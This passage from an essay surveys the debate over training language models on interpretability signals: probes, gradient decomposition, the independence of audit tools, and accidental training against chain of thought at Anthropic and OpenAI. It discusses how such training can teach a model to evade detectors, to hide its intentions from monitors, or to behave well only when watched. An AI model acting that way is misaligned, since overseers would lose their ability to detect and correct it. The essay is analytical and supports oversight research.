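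He also questions whether there is much of a test set to protect. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he regards the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards as experimental. These doubts don't undermine the second premise, because overseers still need independent tools, but they make it less certain that interpretability can yet provide them. Training on internals might also achieve things that training on outputs can't, because it could distinguish a model that gives a good answer for the right reasons from one that gives the same answer only because it has noticed that someone is watching.

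Nanda limits his claim to research. He worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model trains, because these could make it hard to probe the model at all. He also doesn't know whether a new probe would work on a model trained against a frozen probe.

One reply to his post argues that this gets the burden of proof backwards. If a method appears to stop bad behavior, companies will probably use it until someone proves that it hides the behavior instead, and proving that requires a detector that the training hasn't affected. This is a good argument against using the method in products before anyone has done the research, but a weaker one against doing the research, which is how people would find out which detectors still work after the training.

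Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), accepts the objection for language models but argues that it doesn't apply to every possible system. In his picture of the brain, a reward that depends on what someone believes changes their desires but not their beliefs, so training can't directly distort the beliefs that the reward system reads. Byrnes soon added the correction that such a system could still come to repeat bad behavior that the detector happened to miss. Goodfire's frozen copy has the same limitation, because it protects the activations that the probes read but can't make the probes accurate.

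### Choosing among parts of a gradient

Goodfire also has a more ambitious plan, which McGrath sets out in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). For each training example, the software calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change the model to fit the example better. McGrath wants to split the gradient into parts with readable names and let developers choose which parts the model learns from.

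In his example, a text solves a math problem in pirate speech. A sparse autoencoder provides a list of named features, each of which corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. The contribution of feature j is

c_j = average over tokens of a_j (v_j · g),

where a_j is how active the feature is, v_j is its direction, and g is the gradient at the activations. The largest contributions might come from features for mathematics and pirate speech, along with accidental ones such as starting sentences with "So". The developer could then keep the mathematics and drop the pirate speech.

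This also challenges the first premise. If a developer penalizes a pirate detector's readings while the examples still teach pirate speech, the penalty and the examples push the model in opposite directions, and the model can satisfy both by learning pirate speech that the detector misses. If the developer can instead remove the training signal that teaches pirate speech, nothing rewards the model for a low reading. Goodfire calls this "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients.

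The claim is hard to assess. McGrath concedes that deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to fit the examples. He writes that other algorithms work, but he said in the interview that Goodfire holds back some of its research for commercial and safety reasons. The hallucination experiment doesn't test the idea, because it used probe scores as rewards rather than selecting parts of a gradient. The method also depends on accurate feature names. A feature may encode more than its name suggests, as Steerling-8B's "sports" concept does, and an auditor who uses the same list of features will overlook the rest.

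### Keeping separate tools for the audit

In another reply, researchers accept that training on a measure weakens it and that overseers need untouched tools, but deny that training on one tool spoils the rest. McGrath suggests using tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training and saving slower, more powerful ones for the audit. Those could include activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's activations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), by a researcher at the group Aether, recommends holding back probes trained on different data and different layers, and training new probes afterwards.

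How much this helps depends on whether the tools fail in the same cases. Suppose the training probe and the audit probe each miss 10% of made-up claims. If their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same claims, 10% get past both. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. Aether is studying how closely related different monitors are, including whether optimizing against one makes another worse.

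McGrath said that no one should use these techniques on a frontier model until auditors show that they can still find problems at least as well as before. The AuditBench models with planted behaviors would suit such a test. Researchers could train one copy of a model with rewards from a probe and another with rewards from a fact-checker, then compare how often investigators find the hidden behavior in each.

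Made-up facts are an unusually easy case because a web search can check them without a probe, while deception has no equally simple check. Balsam said that he wouldn't currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive, and that there may be purposes for which nobody should ever use them.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* makes a more cautious proposal, that developers should run their evaluations on a version of the model from before the interpretability training and keep that version as widely available as the new one. This protects the tools, because the damage is confined to the retrained model and its descendants. But it raises the transfer question again in reverse, because the auditor inspects the original while the public uses a modified model that the developer has deliberately made to behave differently.

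### What the leading laboratories disclose

Anthropic's 2026 documents describe using model internals in testing, for example to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes this as part of a shift toward studying internal states. The company's August 2026 risk report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment as a property of a model's computation, which may not be visible in its output. The test is what a reasonable person would conclude with full understanding, for example from interpretability tools "that may not currently exist". By that standard, good behavior alone can't rule out misalignment, so tools that training hasn't affected are especially valuable.

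Evidence that a company tests models using their internals doesn't show whether it also trains on them. In 2025 Amodei advised against training on internals, but he didn't promise to avoid it. Nanda wrote that he would be very surprised to see frontier developers use internals in training soon, because it would complicate their highly optimized software. Another commenter estimated that it would take only a few days to set up. OpenAI has published work on training models to confess, but the rewards in that training depend on what the model writes. None of these statements shows whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has trained a deployed model on signals from its internals.

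The companies have disclosed more about a related signal, the written reasoning (chain of thought) that a model produces before it answers. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends monitoring this reasoning as one of several layers of protection, partly because advanced models may eventually learn to hide their intentions. Many researchers therefore want developers to avoid training on it, but some developers have done so by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal and went unnoticed for a long time. Another error had already affected a smaller part of Opus 4.6's training. At OpenAI, a grader with a similar fault scored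 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

These errors show that a policy against training on a signal doesn't establish that nobody did, though they don't show that the companies trained on activations. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research group FAR.AI, calls for laboratories to disclose more about how they detect and reduce deception in training and deployment. The most useful disclosure for an auditor would be a record of every internal signal that affected training, including any that the developer used only to choose between versions of a model.
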